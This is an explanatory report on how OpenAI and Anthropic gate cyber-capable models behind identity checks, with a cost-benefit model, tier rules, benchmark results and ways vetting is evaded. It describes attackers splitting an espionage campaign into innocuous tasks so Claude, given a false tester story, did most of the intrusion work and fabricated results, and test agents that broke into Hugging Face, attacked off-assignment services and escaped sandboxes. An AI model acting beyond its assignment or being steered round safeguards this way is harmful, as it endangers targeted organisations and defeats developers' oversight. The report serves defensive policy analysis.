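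Under Manage Access, Microsoft might get the full model with minimal safeguards. A small security firm might get a version that writes exploits but won't plan a campaign against a named target, and the general public would get the ordinary safeguarded model. The hospital might benefit mostly through a security company that works for it. Identity-based access fits under Manage Access because one of the framework's proposed schemes would let many verified security researchers obtain exploits that the public model refuses to write. Glasswing also fits, since the framework proposed a small coalition of "keystone defenders", and three of the coalition's intended members, Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, later became Glasswing partners.

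Deny by Default differs from blocking because it still lets a few closely vetted defenders use the model. The developer can also keep the model to itself and use it on defenders' behalf, for instance by attacking a hospital supplier's network as a hostile state would and telling the supplier what it found. Deny by Default comes close to blocking only in its most extreme form, where only the developer and governments can use the model.

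Ee and Kraprayoon now worry that developers have concentrated on managing access and neglected promoting it. They say restriction delays useful products, makes developers' claims hard to check, and separates organisations that have the best models from those that don't. They still think the head start from restriction is worth having, provided somebody uses it to turn models into tools that a hospital can run, and sends engineers to help install them.

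### A worked comparison

A hypothetical example illustrates the tradeoff in checking applicants' identities. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access to a model and 100 of them are malicious. If the check stops 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones, it admits 5 malicious applicants and 9,405 honest ones.

Let H be the average extra harm an attacker does by having the model, and let B be the average benefit of giving the model to a defender. Open release admits everyone, so its net benefit is 9,900B − 100H. The net benefit is 9,405B − 5H with verification and zero with blocking.

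Compared with open release, verification stops 95 attackers but also shuts out 495 honest defenders. Open release is better than verification if the lost benefit (495B) is greater than the prevented harm (95H), which means that H/B is below about 5.2 (495/95). Blocking is better than verification if the 5 attackers who get through do more harm than the 9,405 verified defenders do good, which means that H/B is above 1,881 (9,405/5). Verification is the best option when H/B is between these two values.

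| Harm per attacker, H/B | Open release | Verification | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9,700 | 9,395 | 0 |
| 50 | 4,900 | 9,155 | 0 |
| 500 | −40,100 | 6,905 | 0 |
| 3,000 | −290,100 | −5,595 | 0 |

The table gives net benefit in multiples of B. If access for one defender is worth $10,000, verification is best when the average attacker would do between about $52,000 and $18.8 million of extra harm.

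A developer with no way to check identities would have to choose between open release and blocking, and would switch to blocking once H/B passed 99. Compared with that choice, verification takes access away from honest people when H/B is below 99, because they would have had it under open release, and gives access to 9,405 defenders when H/B is above 99, because blocking would have shut them out. Different guesses about H probably explain some of the disagreement over whether identity-based access is restrictive or generous.

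The range of ratios at which verification is the best option depends heavily on the quality of the check. If attackers learn to fool it and half of them get in, the range is only 9.9 to 188. If they don't, but the check rejects 30% of honest applicants, the range is about 31 to 1,386. Letting in more attackers therefore mostly strengthens the case for blocking, while rejecting more honest defenders mostly strengthens the case for open release. The range also depends on the proportion of attackers. If only 10 of the 10,000 applicants were malicious, open release would be best up to a ratio of about 53, because the original check would reject about 500 honest people to stop nine or ten attackers.

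### What happens to H when attackers have substitutes

H counts only the harm that the model adds. Suppose an attacker could do 100B of harm with the restricted model, which is well inside the range where verification is best. If a downloadable model would let him do 96% of that harm anyway, H falls to 4B and open release becomes the best choice. The check would still stop the same attackers, but it would prevent very little of the harm they could do.

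Attackers who are denied a model can also switch to another method of attack. A gang that can't get an exploit for the hospital's server might buy a nurse's stolen password. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which 20% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, 22% with abused login credentials and 16% with phishing.

But defenders can use substitutes too. If GLM-5.3 is nearly as good as the restricted model for both sides, B shrinks along with H and the ratio may hardly change, although the decision matters less. H/B falls only if attackers can replace the model more easily than defenders can. Some security researchers think this has happened. They complain that limits on Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's tier for defenders, put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber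 to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch.

GLM-5.3 came much closer to the best American models at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, so opening a restricted model to everyone would probably add little harm from finding vulnerabilities and more from writing exploits. A developer could reasonably let everyone use its model to search for vulnerabilities but verify users' identities before the model writes an exploit.

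### What the example leaves out

The calculation treats all attackers as equally dangerous, but the five who pass the check are likely to be among the most capable. If those five would have caused half of the total harm, the check prevents only the other half, and blocking becomes preferable at 188 instead of 1,881.

Some defenders also matter more than others. One of the 495 rejected applicants might maintain a library that millions of devices use. But B is lower if many defenders find the same flaw, if maintainers have no time to fix it, or if the model is too expensive to run across a large network. IAPS estimates that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models.

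The example also assumes that the same people would seek access whichever option the developer chooses. Many criminals wouldn't apply to a programme that requires a passport but would use an openly released model, so open release may be worse than the formula suggests. Verification may be better than the formula suggests, because a developer that monitors its users can close an attacker's account after a few days.

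A developer also has to choose before it knows H, and it can't take back published weights if H proves large. Starting with verification delays some useful work, but the developer can still open the model to everyone later if H proves small.

Finally, an average can hide a small chance of disaster. Suppose each attacker who gets in has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage. H is then at least $100 million. With B at $10,000, the ratio of H to B is at least 10,000, far above the point where blocking is better than this check. The developer could still use Deny by Default and give the model to a few dozen organisations, which it can examine much more closely than 10,000 strangers.

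## How identity-based access works at OpenAI and Anthropic

Verification beats open release and blocking in more cases when the check on applicants is good. As part of this check, OpenAI and Anthropic ask who applicants are and what security work they do, then place them in tiers that determine which safeguards to relax. Both companies also control how users log in, monitor what they do with the model, and can revoke their access.

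### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, so it added classifiers to look for suspicious requests. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the classifiers sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker cyber skills. Engineers who verified their identity would face fewer of these restrictions, but teams that wanted a more permissive model needed an invitation.

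Individuals could verify themselves without dealing with OpenAI's staff. Willison (2026) reports that in April, users submitted a photo of a government ID, which the identity-checking company Persona processed. He notes that anyone who wanted OpenAI's best security tools still had to fill in a separate application form.

The best of those tools in April was GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to users in the highest of several new tiers. It could analyse compiled software, the machine instructions that a computer runs. A hospital usually has only the compiled version of its document server, because the maker keeps the source code. GPT-5.4-Cyber could help the hospital's security team look for the missing length check without it. OpenAI also gave the model to CAISI and the UK's AISI to evaluate its capabilities and safeguards.

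GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, at first as a preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI did not expect it to be much more skilled than the ordinary GPT-5.5, because it had trained the model mainly to refuse less. OpenAI released the full version in June and announced it in *Daybreak* (2026), together with new tools for patching software. Daybreak has since become the name of the whole access programme.

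On 10 August OpenAI divided the programme into Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, and Daybreak Red, for advanced vulnerability research and authorised attacks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue removed the systems that screened requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model kept its refusal training, so it answered only slightly more of OpenAI's advanced test requests. Red offered models that OpenAI had trained to refuse less. GPT-5.5-Cyber answered 57.3% of the same requests, and its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, answered 95%.

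One of OpenAI's sample requests is for a Mac program that bypasses Keychain, Apple's password store, and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. Cookies can keep users logged in to websites, so a thief who steals them may be able to take over those users' accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered the request, while Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber refused. In May, OpenAI had said that its safeguards would still block approved users from stealing credentials. A penetration tester could use such a program to show a hospital what an intruder might take from a nurse's laptop, but OpenAI has to trust the tester not to run it on other people's laptops.

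GPT-5.6-Cyber was more permissive than Sol but not better at everything. It was better at finding new vulnerabilities and, on ExploitGym, at turning known ones into exploits. On ExploitBench, Sol did best under the standard limit of 300 steps, but the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. Sol also scored higher on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, probably because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter reports. OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Blue.

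| 2026 | Verified defenders | More closely vetted users |
|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex with fewer blocks | More permissive models, by invitation |
| April | Existing models with fewer blocks | GPT-5.4-Cyber |
| May | GPT-5.5 with fewer blocks | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| August | Blue: GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer blocks | Red: GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| November | Blue: GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with fewer refusals | Red: GPT-5.6-Cyber, plus GPT-6 Cyber with a further approval |

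As of November, Astra, OpenAI's flagship general model, refused as much security work for Blue users as for the public. Red users got a version that refused less, and OpenAI said it was working on offering the same to Blue users.

### Getting and keeping access at OpenAI

Suppose an engineer who works on the hospitals' document server applies for Blue on her own account. Under OpenAI's rules as of mid-November, she needs an eligible paid plan and must turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that requires two secure ways of signing in. At least one must be a hardware security key, a small device that she connects to her computer or phone.

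The key holds a secret that never leaves the device. When she logs in, the key uses the secret to sign a message from OpenAI's website, and the signature works only for that site. A criminal who lures her to a fake login page might get her password, but not a signature he can use. OpenAI accepts only certified keys and checks the model when she registers one. A login secret stored on her phone or in a password manager is not enough.

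OpenAI announced in August that it would require individual users to use hardware keys starting on 1 September. Existing users had until 1 October to comply. The rule makes verified accounts harder to steal but does not stop dishonest users.

Once she has secured her account, the engineer can start the identity check. OpenAI rejects applicants if the check shows that they are under 18, and it doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Its support staff can't overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it. Approved users also have to make legal attestations and do only authorised work.

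An organisation may instead go through an intake process with OpenAI. Since May, organisations have been able to attest that their single sign-on, the login employees use for many services, resists phishing. Red requires its own approval, separate from the one for Blue, and a company that has Red still needs another approval to use GPT-6 Cyber.

Even then, the reduced safeguards apply only where the company turns them on. The owner of its account on OpenAI's API, the service through which programs send requests to the models, has to turn on Daybreak for a particular project, and each request must specify Blue or Red. Requests that specify neither get the standard safeguards. The maker of the document server could therefore use Blue to test its code and keep the standard safeguards on a chatbot that answers customers' questions.

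OpenAI also requires requests to GPT-6 Cyber to come from an approved IP address, which identifies the customer's connection to the internet. A thief who copied the customer's API key, the string of characters that its programs use to identify themselves, couldn't use it from his own connection unless he had broken into the customer's network and sent his requests from there.

Daybreak approval doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps a customer's data. Some customers have zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep their requests and answers. In April OpenAI warned that it might limit these customers' use of its more permissive models, especially through other companies' platforms, where it may know less about the user and the purpose. By November, customers with zero data retention could use GPT-6 Cyber if they set up a safeguard called Private Safety Processing.

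OpenAI keeps monitoring users after it approves them. With GPT-6 Cyber, it added monitoring for actions beyond what the user had authorised and more protection against stolen logins. The system also contacts OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour, according to The Vanguard USA, which cites CyberScoop. OpenAI encourages Daybreak customers who use Codex, its coding agent, to turn on a mode that reviews certain actions before the agent takes them and can block, for example, one that might destroy data.

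The engineer can lose Blue if she turns off Advanced Account Security or no longer has a qualifying key. To get it back, she has to fix the problem and repeat the identity check, and OpenAI may reject her. If she loses her usual ways of signing in, she can use a recovery key, but she has to wait 48 hours. If she has lost the recovery keys too, she may never get back into the account.

OpenAI corrected a technical fault in its verification process, removed Blue from the affected accounts and invited their owners to reapply. It apologised for the disruption but said it would judge the new applications under its current rules, so people who had passed before could fail.

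### GPT-6 Cyber

The strictest of these controls apply to GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that OpenAI trained for security work. OpenAI introduced the model on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes its limited release to concern about misuse. The first users included Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and the security company Calif.

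On the same day, OpenAI made the older GPT-5.6-Cyber available to all Red customers, CNA reports. OpenAI had rated that model High, below the Critical rating it gives GPT-6 Cyber. Under staged access, the wider group therefore got a less dangerous model while a few customers tried the new one.

GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. On a new test of website security, it found 40.3% of the flaws and Astra found 32%, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). It completed 95% of the tasks in RemoteExploitBench, while Astra with Daybreak Blue refused them all. Blue leaves Astra's standard safeguards on, so this comparison is weak evidence of their relative skill. GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, which suggests that the test has about 20.

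These are OpenAI's own measurements, but other organisations confirmed some of the model's findings in real software. Mozilla classified 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities as high severity. The model found these after Mozilla's engineers had already repaired hundreds of flaws found by earlier models, many of them through Project Glasswing, so rescanning the browser with a stronger model was still worthwhile.

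OpenAI's researchers also used GPT-6 Cyber on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs the hospitals' document server. The model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them. Of those 948 vulnerabilities, 588 were previously unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 166 working exploits with the same testing system. The GPT-6 Cyber search cost $1.2 million, according to TechCrunch, or about $1,300 per working exploit.

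Reports differ on how many of these flaws are fixed. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that OpenAI told the software's owners about all the vulnerabilities and that the flaws are patched. ETV Bharat says that much of the repair work is still in progress and that OpenAI has sent maintainers 304 critical Linux findings and proposed patches. ETV Bharat's account is more detailed, and it is more plausible given how long maintainers took to deal with Glasswing's findings.

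Dragos, an industrial security company, tested OpenAI's Red models on a mock power plant. GPT-6 Cyber received almost no information about the plant. It worked out which machines controlled industrial equipment and found two zero-days in software used to manage protective relays, which cut off power when they detect a fault. The flaws could have exposed the settings that determine when the relays act. OpenAI adjusted its safeguards after these tests.

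A model with these skills can also do harm when its user is honest, as OpenAI learned in July when its test agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore tested whether GPT-6 Cyber would attack a tempting service outside its assignment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that, without safety instructions, the model left the service alone in 99.93% of tests, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. When given safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber left it alone in every test.

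The improvement is large, but OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, so the model may do worse in situations that seem less familiar. OpenAI advises customers to run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. But in OpenAI's controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models combined vulnerabilities to escape from sandboxes and run code on the host computers. OpenAI used the results to strengthen its systems, but customers with weaker sandboxes should not rely on sandboxing alone.

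### Anthropic's three tiers

Until 6 October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had one level of access and covered Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic then divided it into three tiers and added the more capable Mythos models. The table shows the rules Anthropic had published by 2 December, including a change due on 15 December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
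|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Authorised penetration testing, simulated attacks, exploit development | Authorised attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Evidence | Identity or business check, description of security work | The same, plus proof of experience in authorised attack work | Authority to test critical systems, description of work that Red Team Access does not allow |
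| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Login rules | Multi-factor login; from 15 December it must resist phishing | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection |
| API keys | Replace every seven days; none from 15 December | Replace every seven days; turn off in Claude Console | Replace every seven days; turn off in Claude Console |
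| Data retention | Required, with some exemptions | Required, with some exemptions | Required, with some exemptions |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks | None |
| Serving customers | Separate approval for each service or product | Separate approval for each service | Separate approval for each service |

Developers manage their use of Anthropic's API through Claude Console. A multi-factor login requires some proof besides a password. Red Team and Specialized applicants must also attest that they control outbound network traffic and run background checks on staff.

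Anthropic is removing API keys because a copied key works until someone cancels it or it expires. It recommends workload identity federation, in which a program proves its identity through the customer's existing login system and receives a temporary credential. A thief might still steal the credential but would have less time to use it.

The engineer who works on the document server belongs in Defense Access. She could apply as an individual with a passport or other government ID, and might also have to take a live selfie. If her employer applied instead, it would supply its legal name, address and registration number. Either way, she could use Claude to investigate an attack or determine whether the missing length check is a real vulnerability. She would need Red Team Access to write an exploit for it.

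Specialized Access is for a much smaller group, whose work could disrupt flight operations, power grids or payments between banks if it went wrong. Operating a power grid isn't enough to qualify, and a utility that wants to investigate alerts and repair flaws belongs in Defense Access. Anthropic reviews every Specialized applicant together with the US government.

### From a testing firm's application to a hospital's network

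The hospital's penetration tester needs Red Team Access, and her firm has to apply because this tier doesn't accept individuals. An established firm can qualify with one piece of evidence in its own name, such as a recognised testing accreditation, full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident-response teams), or a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE (the public catalogue of vulnerabilities).

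A smaller firm with none of these must show that it has been in business for at least a year, publishes information about its testing services and employs at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It also needs a document from the past twelve months, such as a test report with the client's secrets removed. Meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, preferably a link to a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot is usually not enough. As at OpenAI, this evidence does not show that a particular hospital has hired the tester. Companies that test their own systems must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This confirmation is a useful formal commitment, but a confirmation from the applicant is weaker evidence than one from the target's owner.

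If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that tier while it waits for the Red Team decision. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but was taking longer in early December because of high demand.

Approval covers only work on the firm's own systems, so before the tester can use Claude on the hospital's network, her firm must also register its testing as a managed service. The firm's staff must operate the model and give the hospital only finished work that they have reviewed. The hospital can't send Claude requests or see its raw output. Anthropic aims to decide on the managed-service application in about a week. If the firm waits for its Red Team approval before applying, the whole process takes about three weeks, even when Anthropic meets both targets.

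After approval, an administrator has to assign the access to a workspace (a separate area within the firm's account) or a group of employees. For Red Team Access, the firm may add only people on the team it named in its application. In Claude Console, every administrator of the organisation counts towards the limit of 75 people, even those who do no testing. If a firm exceeds the limit, all of its workspaces lose the access until it removes enough people.

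Anthropic keeps enrolled users' data to look for misuse. Organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme internally without Anthropic keeping their data. Anthropic is preparing a system that would let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control.

The programme normally requires that people can review warnings from the automated monitoring. Amazon's Bedrock platform doesn't support this, so only customers with a retention exemption can use the programme there for now. Anthropic's default is stricter than OpenAI's, because Daybreak approval doesn't change a customer's retention settings.

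Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Serving customers without approval is one ground for removal. A firm that fails the initial review can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence, and can keep using Anthropic's public models in the meantime.

### Work that no tier permits

Some activities are prohibited at every approval tier. Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system so users can't reach it), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request in which the user states a malicious purpose. This last rule will stop careless criminals, but others can avoid it by not stating their purpose.

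Safeguards still enforce some of these limits in Red Team Access. Anthropic blocks actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware. The penetration tester can therefore use Claude to show that an intruder could reach the patient records, but cannot use it to encrypt them.

Approved users still sometimes run into blocks on permitted work. Anthropic warns that this can happen in all three tiers and says it is still reducing the errors. At OpenAI, a system may stop a request or send it to another model, or the model may refuse. Daybreak approval reduces these refusals but doesn't eliminate them.

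### How much attack work each Anthropic tier unlocks

Anthropic tested the effect of its access tiers with CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten challenges, and repeated the test with safeguards set for different levels of access. Help Net Security reports the results.

| Access | Attempts that safeguards blocked | Successful attempts |
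|---|---|---|
| Outside the programme | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

The tiers change what a user can obtain. For users outside the programme, the safeguards stopped every attempt at the first prompt. For users with Defense Access, they blocked 92% of attempts. This fits the tier's purpose, because someone investigating an attack rarely needs a model to carry one out.

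All four attempts that got past the Defense Access safeguards succeeded. The safeguards therefore prevented more successes, and the model could often finish a challenge when they missed something. If every attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, a user would have a 57% chance of at least one success in ten tries. The real odds could be very different, because the four successes may have come from only one or two challenges. Repeated blocks would also give Anthropic a reason to examine the account.

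Under Red Team Access, the safeguards did not interfere with any attempt, so the 16 failures probably reflect the model's own limits. For attacks like these, Anthropic depends on admitting the right people and noticing if they misuse the model.

The experiment set the safeguards for each tier directly and nobody had to apply, so it didn't test whether Anthropic admits the right people. If a ransomware gang obtained Red Team Access through a front company, it would get the same settings as an honest firm. To test the vetting, Anthropic could ask outsiders to apply with fake companies and forged evidence, then count how many are approved.

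It also can't show how well Defense Access serves defenders. The challenges involved carrying out attacks, so a high rate of blocks was the intended result. A separate test is needed to measure how often the same safeguards stop malware analysis or incident response, which Anthropic's public models sometimes interrupt.

OpenAI's August figures are similar, with little change under Blue and a large change under Red. The two companies' percentages aren't comparable, because OpenAI counted answers to individual requests and Anthropic counted completed operations. But at both companies, the lower tier mainly helps with defensive work, while the upper tier enables attacks. Vetting mistakes are therefore much more dangerous at the upper tier, where both companies ask for additional approval.

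### Access through other companies' products

Some defenders can benefit from a powerful model without being able to give it instructions. In August Anthropic argued that the greatest danger comes from direct access, because attackers can try to steer the model towards something harmful. A product that returns only a patch or a security alert gives them less opportunity to do so. Anthropic's Claude Security, for example, uses Mythos 5 to search a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, which a person must approve.

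If the maker of the document server had an Enterprise plan, it could use this product to find the missing length check, but it would not get an exploit to show how serious the flaw was. Security companies can apply to sell similar products under Defense Access if their customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

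OpenAI and Anthropic still vet customers who get their models through a reseller. A customer who uses Claude through Google's cloud platform needs Anthropic's approval, and on one of Google's services must also turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model. Amazon's customers need OpenAI's approval to use Daybreak. Otherwise, an applicant whom OpenAI or Anthropic had rejected could buy the same access from a reseller.

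Z.ai's planned vetting for GLM-5.3's most sensitive exploit functions is much easier to avoid. Anyone the company turns away can download the published weights and run the model on rented computers, without an identity check or a hardware key.

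## How verified access can be gamed

Attackers can download GLM-5.3 but not OpenAI's or Anthropic's restricted models. To use those, they have to pass the vetting or get around it. They might pass under a false identity, or take over the account of someone who passed honestly. A real security professional might get approved and then turn to crime. Outsiders might also reach the model through an approved organisation, by breaking in or with help from an employee or contractor.

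As of early December 2026, no attacker was publicly confirmed to have used Daybreak or the Cyber Verification Program in a real attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports no malicious cyber activity on Fable or the Mythos models. That is mildly reassuring, but the period ended before Anthropic opened Mythos to a wider group in October. The attackers in the report also did well enough with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models that most had little reason to go through vetting. But Anthropic says some groups tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes.

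### What a verified identity leaves open

Anthropic can approve a penetration tester's firm without knowing whether the hospital she is targeting has hired it. Permission to test also has limits. The hospital might let the tester attack its document server for one week in March and put the intensive care machines off limits. If she scans those machines or continues into April, she is intruding, even though everything Anthropic verified about her is still true.

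Reviewers mostly see what the applicant chooses to show them. A reviewer at Anthropic can look up a testing certificate in a public register but can't tell from a form whether a firm ran the background checks it claims. If a small firm removes the client's name from its sample test report, the reviewer can't check the report with the client. The reviewer also can't tell from last year's contract who authorised next week's test.

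The hospital could fill part of this gap by confirming the test directly to Anthropic, with a list of machines and dates. Anthropic's published requirements don't include this step. It would delay urgent work, and it wouldn't help when the tester studies a copy of the server program on her own computer, because the resulting exploit would work against any hospital that runs the program. Authorisation is easier to check for bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws, because the company publishes rules on what they may test and the AI developer can read them.

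Intent is harder to establish than authorisation. Anthropic encountered this problem in biology, when a researcher used Claude to design molecules based on animal venoms. His stated goal was new painkillers, but the same method could produce paralysing agents, and his work was part of a state-supported research programme. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in such fields, and that developers also need evidence about the account and the institution behind it. But in this case, an institutional check might only have confirmed that the researcher and his programme were genuine.

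### Spies who said they were security testers

The best-documented case of attackers posing as defenders involves a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and describes as Chinese state-sponsored. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded.

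The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were carrying out defensive tests. They also built software that split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave the jobs to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The software kept track of the overall attack, so no instance had the full context.

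Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to exploitation. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

The GTG-1002 case is weak evidence against identity-based access, because the model acted on the operators' story without anyone at Anthropic having verified it. If access had required a company registration and a testing record, the operators would have needed more than a false claim. A state intelligence service could probably meet those requirements by setting up a company and employing real testers. The case is stronger evidence that users can hide an attack by splitting it into small tasks, since each task would still have looked like ordinary testing if the group had held a verified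 account.

### False identities and front companies

Developers answer false identities with document checks, live selfies and searches of business registers. The lowest tiers can be quick to join. Max Justicz, a robotics executive who looks for software flaws as a hobby, said he joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driver's licence, according to Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*

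Justicz used his access honestly. He pointed GPT-5.6 Sol at code in which he had once found a bug and asked it to find others at least as serious. Two hours later he had a severe vulnerability that could have let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. He reported it to the maintainers, who issued a patch. But the photo of his licence had only established who he was, and a dishonest person could have submitted a photo of their own real licence.

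Criminals already defeat identity checks on other services. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking extortionist, GTG-50020, who automated sign-ups at financial exchanges and online marketplaces, got through their identity checks and stored the verified accounts for later. He also lured people to imitation verification pages, where they completed a genuine identity check while he captured their documents and logged-in sessions.

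These were not AI access programmes, and some of the controls at OpenAI and Anthropic would have hindered him. A hardware key won't sign a login for an imitation site, and a live selfie makes a stolen passport harder to reuse. Neither helps much against an accomplice who is paid to apply under his own name.

A front company can also be a real, registered business. Anthropic says the Chinese AI company MiniMax ran a service reselling access to American models through a shell company with no obvious link to its owner. MiniMax wanted the users' conversations as training data, but a ransomware gang could hide behind a company in the same way. Anthropic's requirements for the age and staffing of small testing firms make this slower and more expensive. They should deter gangs that want quick money more than they deter a government that can plan a year ahead.

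If such methods let half of the malicious applicants through in the earlier example, the check would admit 50 attackers instead of 5. Blocking would then be better when the ratio of harm to benefit exceeded about 188, instead of 1,881.

### Stolen, lent and resold accounts

An attacker who steals an account does not have to pass any check. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes an existing market for AI accounts. One software architect was billed $25,000 for usage he had never authorised, and an organisation was billed nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud. Kirk works for Okta, which sells login security, but Anthropic's investigations support what he reports.

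Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI keys from the companies they broke into. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking political activist, GTG-50029, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed his requests with those of the keys' owners. Anthropic notes that stolen keys also help attackers hide, because their activity appears to come from the rightful customer.

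A stolen account would hide misuse much better if it were verified. Writing exploits would stand out on a hospital billing department's account, but not on a penetration tester's, because her firm does that kind of work every day.

Hardware keys and short-lived API keys are the main defences against theft. Under Anthropic's seven-day limit, a key stolen by the ShinyHunters affiliates would have expired within a week, though they could have taken the replacement if they were still inside the customer's network.

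An attacker can get around even a strong login by stealing a session token, the data stored on a user's computer that keeps her logged in. Anthropic describes malicious software, disguised as AI tools, that collected these tokens and sent the attacker new ones whenever the victim logged in again. A hardware key secures the login but can't protect a token on an infected computer. Short sessions and checks on the device reduce the risk.

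Login controls are even less effective when the account holder cooperates. The tester could sign in with her own key and let a friend type, or run requests for a stranger who pays her. To OpenAI or Anthropic, this would look like a normal session from the right device. Tying access to named users and threatening to revoke it discourage this kind of sharing, and investigators might notice if she suddenly worked twice as many hours or on unfamiliar targets.

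### Professionals who turn to crime

Background checks and professional certificates are meant to keep out dishonest professionals, but they describe people's pasts, which can reveal little about what they will do next. In 2025, federal prosecutors in Florida charged two men with using the ALPHV, or BlackCat, ransomware to extort American companies, including a medical device company and a doctor's office. One of the men had managed incident response at a security company, and the other negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims.

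Both pleaded guilty in December 2025. According to the US Justice Department, they and an accomplice, who also worked in cybersecurity, had agreed to give the ransomware's operators 20% of any ransom. One victim paid about $1.2 million in bitcoin. The attacks took place in 2023 and had no connection with AI access programmes. But Defense Access is meant for people such as incident-response managers, and before this manager's arrest his employer could have vouched for him in good faith.

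A record of helping companies can also be misleading. One of the attackers linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have received bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. Anthropic doesn't say whether it confirmed the payments. If they were real, they would have strengthened an application to Anthropic's Defense Access, which admits bug bounty hunters and accepts links to their public profiles as evidence.

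People at the start of their careers are harder still to judge. Anthropic traced an espionage operation against about 50 organisations to a group that included two Chinese computer science undergraduates. One had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security job at another. His group used Claude to search a major security product for flaws and found several that nobody had reported. His experience would have counted in his favour, though an accurate identity check would have excluded him because he lived in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

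Developers can reduce this risk by giving each professional only the access her work needs. An incident responder rarely has to write an exploit, so Defense Access would have given the Florida defendants limited help with an attack. A dishonest penetration tester is a worse problem, because she would misuse the same capabilities she needs for her job. Against her, the developer must rely mostly on deterrence, since it has her name and often a record of her requests. That record should make prosecution easier, but the threat of prosecution may not deter everyone. The two men in Florida broke the law even though their colleagues investigated ransomware for a living.

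### Approved organisations that leak

A group of outsiders reportedly got into Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. They belonged to a private online forum, and one of them worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group used this person's credentials. They also had to work out where the model was running. Fortune (2026) reports that they guessed the location from Anthropic's past practices, which they had learned about from data hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

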